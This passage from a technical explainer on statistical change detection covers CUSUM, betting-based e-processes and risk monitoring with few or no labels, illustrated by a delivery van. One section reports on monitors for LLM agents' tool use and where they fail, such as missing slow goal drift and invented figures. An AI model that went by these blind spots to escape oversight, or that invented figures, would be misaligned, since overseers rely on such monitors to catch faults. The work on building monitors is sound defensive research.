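The monitor raises an alarm when *W*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*. The symbols have these meanings:

- *x*ₜ is the reading at step *t*, here the residual divided by its normal standard deviation.
- *f*₀(*x*ₜ) is the probability density of that reading under nominal behaviour, and *f*₁(*x*ₜ) is its density after the change. The builder has to specify both.
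- The natural logarithm of their ratio is positive if the reading fits the changed behaviour better and negative if it fits nominal behaviour better.
- *W*ₜ is the running score. The maximum with zero stops a long normal period from pushing the score far below zero, which would delay a later alarm.

Suppose nominal residuals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the change moves the mean to 1. The log-likelihood ratio then simplifies to *x*ₜ − 0.5. In the following run, the threshold is 3 and the change comes after the third reading.

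| Reading | *x*ₜ | *x*ₜ − 0.5 | *W*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 (alarm) |

The alarm comes four readings after the change, although no single reading deviates by close to three standard deviations. The builder runs a second score with the sign reversed to detect braking that is stronger than predicted.

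The *average run length* is the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For CUSUM it is at least *e*ʰ because the ratio *f*₁/*f*₀ averages exactly 1 under nominal behaviour. The running product of these ratios, started at any given reading, therefore has a probability of at most *e*⁻ʰ of ever reaching *e*ʰ. CUSUM in effect starts a new product at every reading and stops when any of the products reaches *e*ʰ. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, sets out his theorem that this bound on the probability implies a mean waiting time of at least *e*ʰ.

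With a threshold of 3, the bound guarantees an average of at least 20 readings before a false alarm, but the true average in this example is close to 120. The bound holds only if *f*₀ is correct and the readings are independent.

### The shortest possible delay

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay. In 1971 Lorden asked how short the delay could be for a given average run length. He judged each test by its *worst-case mean delay*, the average delay when the change comes at the worst time, after the least favourable earlier readings. For CUSUM, the least favourable readings are those that leave the score at zero.

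After the change, the score rises on average by the same amount with each reading. This amount is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the changed distribution from the nominal one. In words, it is the average logarithm of how much more probable a reading is under the changed behaviour than under nominal behaviour, taken over readings that come after the change. A large divergence means that a few readings suffice to tell the two apart. The score has to climb from zero to about the logarithm of the average run length, so

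worst-case mean delay ≈ ln(average run length) / Kullback–Leibler divergence

Lorden proved that for long average run lengths no test can have a substantially shorter delay than this, and that CUSUM achieves it. In 1986 George Moustakides strengthened the result by proving that, for any required average run length, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case mean delay of any test when its threshold is set to give exactly that run length. Some statisticians consider Lorden's criterion too pessimistic. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed one that takes the worst time for the change but averages over the readings before it. Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, characterised the best test under Pollak's criterion for any finite average run length and showed how to compute rules arbitrarily close to it.

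Suppose the van's operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 hours of braking. At 50 readings a second, this is an average run length of 1.8 × 10⁸ readings, whose natural logarithm is about 19. When a normal distribution shifts by δ standard deviations and keeps its spread, the divergence is δ²/2. For a shift of one standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5, so the delay is 19 / 0.5 = 38 readings, or 0.76 seconds. The table gives the delay for three shifts, each with a test designed for that shift.

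| Shift in standard deviations | Divergence | Delay in readings | Delay in seconds | Readings by Siegmund's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 152 | 3.0 | 127 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 38 | 0.76 | 35 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.08 | 4 |

These delays are first-order approximations. Among other things, they ignore how far the score jumps past the threshold at the alarm. The last column uses a finer approximation by David Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) applies to factory inspection. Some of the difference between the two arises because the bound on false alarms is conservative. It guarantees 1,000 hours between false alarms at a threshold of 19, but that threshold gives about 6,400 hours, and a threshold of about 17.1 is enough for 1,000.

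The delay depends far more on the size of the shift than on the tolerance for false alarms. Halving the shift quadruples the delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, allowing a false alarm every ten hours instead of every 1,000 shortens the delay only from 0.76 to 0.58 seconds. An operator who needs a faster alarm should therefore first look for a better sensor or a more accurate model, since halving the noise doubles the shift in standard deviations. Extra tests also add little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Running eight scores, one in each direction for four residuals, while keeping a total of one false alarm per 1,000 hours adds about four readings to the delay of 38.

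A builder rarely knows how large the change will be. A CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation still responds quickly to a larger one. When the van loses a fifth of its braking force, the score reaches the threshold in four or five readings, about a tenth of a second. Whether that is soon enough depends on the van's speed and stopping distance. The CUSUM responds much more slowly to a smaller shift. At 0.3 standard deviations, the score still falls on average, and the alarm takes more than six minutes. Running several scores, each designed for a different shift, reduces this delay, and other tests exist for changes whose form is unknown.

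### Where the calculation fails

CUSUM works because its score tends to fall before a change and rise after it. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) shows in simulations what happens when the score is built from the wrong distributions. If the score rises before any change, only a very large threshold prevents frequent false alarms, and if it falls after the change, the detection delay becomes very long. The proofs of Lorden and Moustakides cover neither case because they apply to a score built from the true distributions.

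**Correlated residuals.** The calculation treats each reading as new evidence, but a bump or a gust of wind affects many readings in a row. If each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, high residuals come in runs, and a threshold meant to give one false alarm per 1,000 hours gives roughly one a minute. The usual remedy is to *pre-whiten* the data, which means fitting a model that predicts each residual from the previous ones and monitoring only the prediction error. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) does this with data from an aluminium smelter. Pre-whitening corrects the false-alarm rate, but each of the van's readings still carries only a third as much evidence as an independent one, so the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises from 38 readings to about 114, or 2.3 seconds. Sampling faster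 would help less than it seems, because readings closer together are usually more strongly correlated.

An error in the estimated baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated a CUSUM with a threshold that gives an average run length of 100 when the nominal mean is known. They then estimated the mean from past readings, as is necessary in practice. The average run length varied substantially between estimates, even with 1,000 past readings. The effect is worse for monitors designed to raise few false alarms. If the van's baseline is too low by 0.1 standard deviations, a typical error with 100 independent readings, the time between false alarms falls from 1,000 hours to about 40. With 1,000 readings, the typical error is about 0.03 standard deviations, which can still reduce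 the time to about 360 hours.

At 50 readings a second, a thousand readings cover only 20 seconds on one road with one load, so the number of separate trips matters more than the number of readings. Gandy and Kvaløy proposed a correction that uses the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

1. Draw many artificial baselines of the same size from the recorded one, with replacement.
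2. For each artificial baseline, calculate the threshold that would be needed if the recorded baseline were the truth, and compare it with the threshold the artificial one suggests.
3. Raise the real threshold by enough to cover most of these differences.

In their example, the corrected threshold gave an average run length of at least 100 with a probability of about 90 per cent, but modestly increased the detection delay. The method cannot correct for conditions absent from the record, such as a van's first winter.

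A test for a one-standard-deviation shift accumulates evidence steadily only once the mean has moved by more than half a standard deviation, which may take months in a slowly ageing sensor. With a fixed baseline, alarms become more frequent in the meantime, but an engineer may dismiss them as false because a small error in the baseline would affect the score in the same way. Regularly updating the baseline stops these alarms but may also hide the fault. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) describes a compromise in which a CUSUM first detects a lasting shift in a motor's residuals and the software then moves the baseline to their new mean. In the worst case this adjustment could mask a real fault, so the method includes a time lag intended to keep readings from the fault out of the adjustment.

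**Some changes do not affect the residual.** If *f*₁ and *f*₀ are the same for the monitored signal, the divergence is zero, and no threshold can make the expected delay shorter than the wait for a false alarm. For example, a wheel-speed sensor that freezes at zero while the van is parked does not change the residual until the van moves. *UAV-SEAD* lists stuck and drifting sensors among the faults that are particularly hard to detect. A builder can sometimes expose such a fault with a deliberate test, such as a light touch of the brakes before each trip.

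### CUSUM on AI agents' tool use

The same method can monitor software agents that call tools such as searches and calculators. The monitor has to learn a model of how such an agent normally behaves, because physics does not supply one. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built such a monitor and evaluated it on 2,823 agent runs. The runs covered three software frameworks, three small open language models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

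At every step, the basic version of the monitor records 43 numbers in three groups: a compact fingerprint of the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of the action, such as its type, duration and any error.

1. An *echo-state network*, a network with fixed random connections and only a simple trained output layer, predicts the next step's numbers. It trains on successful runs alone, in under two seconds.
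2. The monitor divides each prediction error by its usual size and turns the largest into a *surprise* value, *q*ₜ. It averages this over several networks.
3. A separate CUSUM for each group adds up the surprise: *S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*(*q*ₜ) − κ). Here *z* rescales the surprise relative to healthy runs, and κ is an allowance that makes the score fall during normal operation.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest of the three scores passes a threshold. Dubey set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of separate healthy runs would exceed it.

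The surprise is not the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so neither the *e*ʰ bound nor Lorden's delay formula applies. The false-alarm rate depends entirely on the healthy runs used to set the threshold.

In most episodes with failures, Dubey introduced the failure deliberately, so the step when it began was known. Detection varied widely between types of failure and between the nine sets of agent runs in the main comparison.

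| Failure | Share of failures detected, lowest to highest set |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats the same steps | 48–100% |
| Tool errors cascade | 17–100% |
| Agent abruptly changes goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

Accumulating evidence across steps helped most when the agent ran for many steps after the failure began. Across 1,002 introduced failures, Dubey compared the cumulative monitor with one that judged each step separately. The cumulative monitor detected 9 percentage points more of the failures when at most three steps remained, and 40 points more when at least nine remained. This fits the theory because a CUSUM needs readings after the change, and many agent tasks end after a few steps. In an outside collection of 1,882 agent runs, 61 per cent of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first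 error. The monitor detected only 4.8 per cent of failures in that collection, about the same as its permitted false-alarm rate.

Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and applied it to another that performed the same tasks. The monitor then raised false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs and separated good runs from bad ones no better than chance. Recalibrating it on the new model restored most of its ability to tell them apart. An operator who replaces an agent's model, or changes its tools or settings, therefore has to collect new healthy runs before relying on the alarms.

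The monitor also missed slow changes of goal, because each step remained close to the prediction from the step before. When an agent invented a figure, the score stayed flat because the false number did not change the agent's pattern of actions. Adding measurements of the tools' results raised detection of corrupted content from 27 to 58 per cent in a pooled set of 313 such failures, but the monitor still could not detect a wrong number in the right format without an outside reference.

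For these failures, simple checks of the agent's work did better than the behavioural monitor. One check recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96 per cent of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the behavioural monitor caught 54 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in those runs, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93 per cent of failures without a false alarm. The checks suit tasks with a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls, which many tasks lack.

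The agent could also use these checks to correct its errors. In 55 failed runs, Dubey returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts, then told it which check had failed but not the right answer. The agent succeeded in 45 per cent of these cases, compared with 16 per cent when it simply tried again.

Failures that nobody introduced deliberately are the closest test of unforeseen ones, but the evidence on them is thin and mostly discouraging. Of 30 ordinary runs with a setting that made the model's output more random, 11 failed. Seven of these ended without an answer, and a five-line completion check caught all seven. Three contained invented counts, and the behavioural monitor caught one of them. Even after recalibration for that setting, the monitor raised false alarms on 36 per cent of healthy runs. All the language models dated from 2024 or 2025, and the tasks were research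 exercises and simulated tool use, so the detection rates may not carry over to current agents with longer tasks. Longer runs would, however, give a cumulative test more steps to draw on.

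## Testing continuously when the form of the change is unknown

CUSUM, the running score described above, needs a model of the readings after the change, which a builder does not have for an unforeseen failure. A builder who can describe only nominal behaviour might instead run an ordinary statistical test every second to check whether the readings still fit that description. At the 5 per cent level, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so testing fresh data every second produces one about every 20 seconds. If each test uses all the data collected so far, false alarms are less frequent, but one is still certain to occur eventually.

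In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a test at the 10 per cent level. The false-alarm rate stayed near 10 per cent when they checked each data sequence once, but soon rose well above that when they checked after every new observation. The usual correction divides the permitted false-alarm probability among the checks, for example in proportion to 1/*i*² for the *i*-th check. If the total is 5 per cent, the hundredth check is allowed only about three in a million, so the test becomes slow to detect a change.

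### Searching over possible changes

The *generalised likelihood ratio* keeps the form of CUSUM but searches for the change that best explains the data. After *n* readings the score is

*G*ₙ = max over *k* and θ of Σ log [*f*(*x*ᵢ; θ) / *f*₀(*x*ᵢ)], summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

Here *k* is a possible starting time for the change, θ describes its possible size or shape, and *f*₀ is the nominal density. In the seven braking residuals used earlier to illustrate CUSUM, the best explanation, with a score of about 3.5, is a shift of 1.18 standard deviations starting at the third reading. The actual shift was one standard deviation and started at the fourth reading.

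In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) acknowledged that this method often works well in practice but listed several drawbacks. The search covers only changes that the builder's formula can describe. For instance, a search for shifts in the mean cannot detect that a sensor has frozen at its nominal average. Memory and computing time also grow with every reading. Limiting the search to a recent window prevents this growth, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown.

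The threshold is also hard to set, because choosing θ after seeing the data inflates the likelihood ratio. For a single normally distributed reading *x*, the best-fitting shift gives a likelihood ratio of exp(*x*²/2), whose average under nominal behaviour is infinite. The simple argument that bounds CUSUM's false alarms therefore fails, and the builder has to find the threshold by simulation or by approximations for long run lengths.

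### Betting against nominal behaviour

A *betting test* avoids this difficulty by fixing each bet before the next observation arrives. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the system is worse than its nominal limit. While the system respects the limit, no strategy can make money on average, so a large fortune is evidence that the system has exceeded it. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the gambler's wealth after *t* observations as

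*M*ₜ = [1 + λ₁(*z*₁ − ε)] × [1 + λ₂(*z*₂ − ε)] × … × [1 + λₜ(*z*ₜ − ε)]

- *z*ᵢ is the loss at step *i*, a number from 0 to 1. It can simply be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.
- ε is the highest average loss that the nominal hypothesis allows.
- λᵢ is the stake, which may depend on earlier losses but not on *z*ᵢ. It lies between 0 and 1/ε, so that the wealth never becomes negative.

If the expected loss at each step, given everything before it, is at most ε, then each factor has an expected value of at most 1. The wealth is then an *e-process*, a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 whenever an observer decides to stop watching. *Ville's inequality* limits how often such a score can become large:

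P(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/α at any time *t*) ≤ α

In the proof, the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches a level *c*, or at some distant closing time if it never does. The expected wealth at that point is at most 1. It is also at least *c* times the probability of having reached *c*, because wealth is never negative. That probability is therefore at most 1/*c*, however distant the closing time. Setting the alarm threshold at *c* = 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life to at most α, even if the monitor checks the score after every observation.

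The builder only has to specify the nominal limit and a way of betting. The cause of the extra failures does not matter, and a poor bet delays the alarm but does not cause more false alarms. The observations need not be independent, but the limit has to hold at every step given what has already happened. Suppose the delivery van fails on 0.5 per cent of trips in dry weeks and 3 per cent in wet weeks, and a fifth of the weeks are wet. Its average failure rate is 1 per cent, yet a long wet spell violates a limit of 1 per cent and may trigger an alarm. The builder would need a separate limit for wet weather.

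### An example with a failure rate

A trip counts as a failure if a remote operator has to take over. The nominal hypothesis is that at most 1 per cent of trips fail, and the bet is on a failure rate of 10 per cent. Each trip multiplies the score by the probability of its outcome at a 10 per cent failure rate divided by its probability at a 1 per cent rate. A failure multiplies the score by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and a success multiplies it by 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.909. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the expected factor is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1, and at lower rates it is less than 1.

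With α = 0.05, the alarm comes when the score reaches 20. The table follows one possible run.

| Trips | Outcome | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | nine successes | 0.42 |
| 10 | failure | 4.2 |
| 11–15 | five successes | 2.6 |
| 16 | failure | 26 (alarm) |

One failure can raise the score to 10 at most, so no alarm is possible before the second failure. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln 0.909 ≈ 0.144 per trip. Dividing ln 20 by 0.144 gives an estimate of about 21 trips to an alarm. The exact average is about 27, because the last failure usually raises the score well past 20. By then the van has failed between two and three times on average. That many failures may be acceptable if they are takeovers but not if they are collisions, so a monitor of this kind should count a milder event that comes before the harm.

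The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. If the van's failure rate triples to 3 per cent, the monitor will probably never raise an alarm, because at failure rates below about 4 per cent, successes lower the score faster than failures raise it. One remedy is to split the starting money among several bets, which preserves the guarantee because the average of several e-processes is also an e-process. With equal stakes on 3, 10 and 30 per cent, the monitor can detect a rate of 3 per cent, but only after about 310 trips. Detecting a rate of 10 per cent then takes about 28 trips instead of 21.

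The operator needs evidence that the nominal failure rate is at most 1 per cent, because the 5 per cent bound on false alarms no longer applies if the true rate is, for example, 2 per cent. About 300 approval trips without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is within the 1 per cent limit.

### Restarting the evidence

A score that starts on the first day loses ground for as long as all goes well. After 200 trips without a failure, the van's score is about five in a billion. If the failure rate then jumps to 10 per cent, the approximate delay is 153 trips instead of 21. CUSUM's floor at zero prevents this, and the *e-detectors* of Shin and colleagues do much the same for any e-process. They start a new e-process at every observation and combine all of them, by taking either the sum or the largest. When each e-process is a product of factors *L*ₙ, as in the van example,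 the monitor needs to store only the latest value:

- Sum: *M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1)
- Maximum: *M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × max(*M*ₙ₋₁, 1)

Both start from *M*₀ = 0. In the sum, the gambler adds one unit of money before each observation, so under nominal behaviour the expected wealth at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations. The wealth at an alarm is at least 1/α, so the average run length is also at least 1/α.

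Once the evidence restarts, a threshold of 20 therefore no longer limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent. It guarantees only an average of at least 20 trips before one. The true averages at a failure rate of 1 per cent are higher, at about 100 trips for the sum and 730 for the maximum. With the sum, a single failure after two successes is enough to trigger an alarm. To guarantee an average of at least 1,000 trips, the builder raises the threshold to 1,000. The delay in detecting a true failure rate of 10 per cent is then about 48 trips, however long the van has been running.

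Which guarantee is better depends on what happens after an alarm. An average run length suits an alarm that leads to an inspection, after which the monitor starts again. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a further bound that makes this guarantee easier to plan with. If an e-detector's threshold is *A*, the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* observations is at most *m*/*A*. With a threshold of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm over 50 trips is at most 5 per cent. A bound on the lifetime probability of a false alarm is better when an alarm withdraws a vehicle permanently. In a fleet of 1,000 healthy vans, a 5 per cent bound means that on average no more than 50 are ever withdrawn by mistake.

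A monitor can restart and still keep the lifetime bound if the starting stakes of all the e-processes add up to at most 1. Later starts get smaller stakes, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. With the stakes that Saha and Ramdas suggest, the van's delay after 200 successful trips is about 87 trips, which is shorter than the 153 without restarts but well above 21.

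Shin and colleagues tested an e-detector on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. Their nominal hypothesis was that the team lost by at least one point on average, and they wanted to detect a change to winning by more than one point on average. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin above 80 points, and guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned. A conventional method would have needed a model for scores whose average and spread varied from season to season.

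In some systems the nominal rate is unknown but should stay constant. Shekhar and Ramdas (2024), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, start a new running estimate at every observation, each with a margin of error that holds at all times. They raise the alarm when no single value lies within all the margins, and the average run length is again at least 1/α. Saha and Ramdas use e-processes for the same purpose and raise the alarm only when every possible constant behaviour has become implausible. They also prove that a monitor with lifetime control cannot generally guarantee detection here. If a van's failure rate has always been 10 per cent, that is its nominal rate, and the monitor must stay silent with a probability of at least 1 − α. When the rate changes to 10 per cent, the finite record from before the change can rarely rule out that it was 10 per cent all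 along, so there is some chance that the monitor will never detect the change.

### Alarms for harmful change only

Many changes need no response. For example, a balancing controller stayed well within its safety limits with a pole of unfamiliar length. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore designed a test that responds only when a model's *risk*, its expected loss, exceeds the original risk by more than a chosen tolerance. Later work on monitoring with missing labels builds on their method, which has three steps.

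1. Before deployment, calculate an upper confidence bound *U* on the model's risk from a sample with known answers, or *labels*.
2. During operation, calculate a lower bound *L*ₜ on the average risk so far. It comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability.
3. Raise the alarm when *L*ₜ > *U* + ε_tol, where ε_tol is the tolerance.

If *U* fails with probability at most δ_S and the confidence sequence fails with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. In the simulations, with a sample of 1,000 labelled cases, *U* was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a measured error rate of 20 per cent and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would come once the lower bound passed about 27.5 per cent.

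The method makes no assumption about the kind of change and allows the data to keep drifting afterwards. But the operator must learn the true answers, even if late, and the loss must have an upper limit. Otherwise, a rare and enormous loss could dominate the risk without appearing in any sample. For the van, a collision therefore has to count as some fixed multiple of a scratched bumper.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a small neural network trained to read clean handwritten digits. They distorted the digits in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. Motion blur and a zigzag line across the digit look worse but did not consistently trigger the alarm. In a second test, on photographs with three densities of artificial fog, only the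 densest fog consistently reduced performance by more than the 5-point tolerance. These experiments support measuring losses directly, because a person judging by eye would have ranked the dangers wrongly.

An average over the whole period of operation responds slowly to a late change. Suppose the van completes 1,000 trips with a failure rate of 1 per cent, and the rate then jumps to 10 per cent. The average takes another 125 trips to reach 2 per cent, and the lower bound reaches it later still. The betting test of Timans and colleagues concerns the risk at each moment, so its hypothesis is false from the first trip after the jump. However, a single score running since the start still carries its earlier losses. Timans and colleagues also pointed out that when several settings of a model are monitored at once, the false-alarm bound holds for each setting over time, but not for all the settings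 together.

### Monitoring without labels

Labels often arrive late or are expensive to collect. A bank learns whether a borrower has defaulted only years after the loan, and nobody checks every object that the van's camera identifies. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that estimates the first one's errors. The estimates can be crude, because the method uses them only to separate large errors from small ones. On labelled data, the researchers choose a cut-off for the estimate that flags as many large errors as possible while at most 20 per cent of the flags are wrong. During operation, the monitor tracks the share of cases above the cut-off. It subtracts the share of wrong flags found in the labelled data and a margin for uncertainty, and raises an alarm if the result is too high.

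The bound on false alarms assumes that, on average over the period of operation, wrong flags make up no larger a share of all cases than they did in the labelled data. Nobody can check this assumption without labels. When Amoukou and colleagues checked it using the true answers, it held in only about half of their experiments, although in the rest the share was often less than one percentage point too high.

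The monitor was tested on thousands of changes created in four data sets, on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. Each change was made by removing part of the training data, such as most of the cases above the median of one feature, and gradually bringing it back during operation. The error estimators explained only 10 to 26 per cent of the variation in the errors, but the monitor still detected 83 per cent of the harmful changes, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. When the estimated errors were put directly into the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, it detected 67 per cent of the harmful changes, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false. The comparison is imperfect because each method was scored against the changes it would have detected with the true errors, and these sets differed.

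The monitor performed much worse on changes that the researchers had not created. They trained a model for each US state to predict from 2014 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and to data up to 2018. Only 1.9 per cent of the monitor's alarms were false, but it missed 52 per cent of the harmful changes. Using the estimated errors directly missed 99 per cent. A rival method called Detectron trains a new model to disagree with the old one. With 8,593 observations from the health data, it detected 98 per cent of harmful changes, but 60 per cent of its alarms were false. The monitor of Amoukou and colleagues detected 74 per cent, and 4 per cent of its alarms were false.

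The error estimator may become unreliable under the change it is supposed to reveal. Suppose that it flags 10 per cent of the van's camera pictures in the labelled data, and that 2 of these 10 percentage points are wrong flags. If a new street-lighting scheme makes harmless pictures look difficult, the estimator may start to flag 20 per cent. The monitor still subtracts only 2 points, calculates that large errors have risen from 8 to 18 per cent, and raises a false alarm. If mud on the lens instead causes mistakes in bright pictures, which the estimator has learned to treat as easy, it still flags 10 per cent, and the monitor raises no alarm however many mistakes the camera system makes.

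The assumption rules out false alarms but not missed failures. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) sets a similar condition for models that adjust themselves in use. Its substitute for the loss must keep distinguishing low losses from high ones as the data change. In the exact form of that condition, large errors that the substitute overlooks offset wrong flags, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy. A monitor can therefore meet the condition for its false-alarm guarantee because it misses failures.

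The estimator learns from errors that have already happened, which is a serious weakness for unforeseen failures. In one of Amoukou and colleagues' tests, an image classifier performed poorly on men with blond hair. The estimator had trained on part of the same collection of photographs, which presumably included such men. When a failure is absent from the labelled data, the estimator has no such examples to learn from.

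### Monitoring with a few labels

Even one label at each step removes the need for the assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing labels, then correct the guesses with a few true ones. At each step, their estimate of the risk is

*R̂* = η*A* + *B* − η*C*

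- *A* is the average loss on the unlabelled cases, calculated with guessed labels.
- *B* is the average loss on the labelled cases, calculated with true labels.
- *C* is the average loss on the same labelled cases, calculated with guessed labels.
- η determines how far the estimate relies on the guesses. The method sets it from earlier data.

*A* and *C* have the same expected value, so their errors cancel and *R̂* is correct on average, however bad the guesses are. Good guesses reduce the random variation in *R̂*, so the lower bound on the risk rises sooner. If the guesses get worse after a change, the method gradually reduces η and relies more on the true labels. The alarm may then come later than it would with the true labels alone, but the bound on false alarms still holds.

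The cancellation requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the inputs the system receives at that time. If the van's operator labels only the pictures that staff find easy to judge, the estimate will be biased and the guarantee will not hold.

Each step of the experiments supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. Zhang and colleagues first added increasing noise to an image classifier's inputs. The average risk passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. The label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* raised no alarm during the experiment.

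The other main test used a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions, with harder questions added from step 200. The average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the guessed labels and at about step 530 without them. A more accurate labelling model made the alarm come earlier, on average at step 450 with the strongest of five models, compared with step 509 with the weakest.

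The guessed labels shortened the delay between the risk passing the limit and the alarm by about 20 per cent in the picture test and 12 per cent in the language test, a modest gain for 15 extra cases at every step. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime, which is generous, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delays. Even with the guessed labels, the alarm in the language test came about 300 steps after the harder questions arrived, and the model kept answering questions during that time.

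## Monitoring a system that keeps learning

The tests described so far compare a system with a fixed description of its nominal behaviour. An adaptive system departs from that description even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the delivery van learns to start braking two metres earlier, which gives cyclists behind it more warning. A monitor that compares braking points with those recorded at approval will keep raising an alarm, even though the change is an improvement. Updating the baseline as the van learns could prevent these alarms, but it could also make a fault part of the baseline, so that the monitor no longer detects it.

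### How a slow fault disappears

A common moving baseline *b* shifts a fraction *w* of the way towards each new reading *x*:

*b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₁ + *w*(*x*ₜ − *b*ₜ₋₁)

If a fault moves the reading by an amount *d* on every trip, the gap between reading and baseline grows until it reaches *d*/*w*. The baseline then also moves by *d* per trip, so the gap stays the same however large the fault becomes.

Suppose the van loses 20 per cent of its braking force over 2,000 trips. At the noise level assumed earlier, this is a shift of five standard deviations, or 0.0025 per trip. With one reading per trip and *w* = 0.02, the gap never exceeds 0.125 standard deviations. The CUSUM described earlier starts to accumulate evidence only at 0.5, so it would miss the fault. With *w* = 0.002, the gap would reach about 1.2, which the CUSUM would detect. But the baseline would then take about 350 trips to absorb half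 of a harmless change, such as new tyres, and false alarms would continue in the meantime.

Adaptation can also hide damage from a monitor that uses a fixed baseline, as with the van's thinning brake pads. If an ordinary stop needs 40 per cent of full brake pressure and the brakes lose half their effect, the van learns to apply 80 per cent. A harder stop that used to need 60 per cent now needs 120, which the brakes cannot supply. Engineers call the range of commands available to a controller its *authority*, and the damage becomes visible only when that authority runs out. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that pilots of the research aircraft generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the adaptive controller compensated.

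### Five design choices

A builder can stop the learning while the van is in service. The van records its trips, the operator retrains the software between operating periods, and engineers test each new version and record a new baseline before release. Nominal behaviour then stays fixed within each period, so the false-alarm bounds for CUSUM and e-processes can apply. But the van cannot adapt to a brake that fails on the road. Repeatedly resetting the baseline can also hide a fault, just as a moving average can. Twelve monthly shifts of 0.4 standard deviations might each look harmless, but together they amount to 19 per cent of the braking force. Engineers should therefore compare each baseline with the first one as well as with the previous one.

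If the van has to learn on the road, the amount it has adapted is a useful signal. In the brake example, the measured slowing stays normal while the learned pressure correction doubles. An alarm set at a correction of 1.25 would go off when the brakes had lost a fifth of their force. The rate of change helps with diagnosis, because a correction that jumps during one stop suggests a burst line, while one that rises slowly over a year suggests wear. Monitoring adaptation works best when each learned number has a physical meaning, which the weights of a large neural network usually lack.

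Engineers can also limit the learned part's commands, for example to within 15 per cent of the pressure that the approved program would apply. They can then analyse the worst case without understanding what the van has learned. However, the limit will also block a larger correction when the van needs one.

Comparing the system with a frozen copy of the approved model keeps slowly developing faults visible. This comparison will also flag improvements, so its alarms are better suited to prompting an inspection than an emergency stop.

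The monitor can also learn. If it learns only from the van's recent behaviour, it may learn to treat faults as normal, as described above. Learning from outcomes, such as whether each delivery succeeded, reduces this risk because a fault that makes deliveries fail does not change what counts as success. However, someone has to supply the outcomes, and the monitor cannot use them to detect damage that has not yet caused a failure.

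### NASA's adaptive F-15

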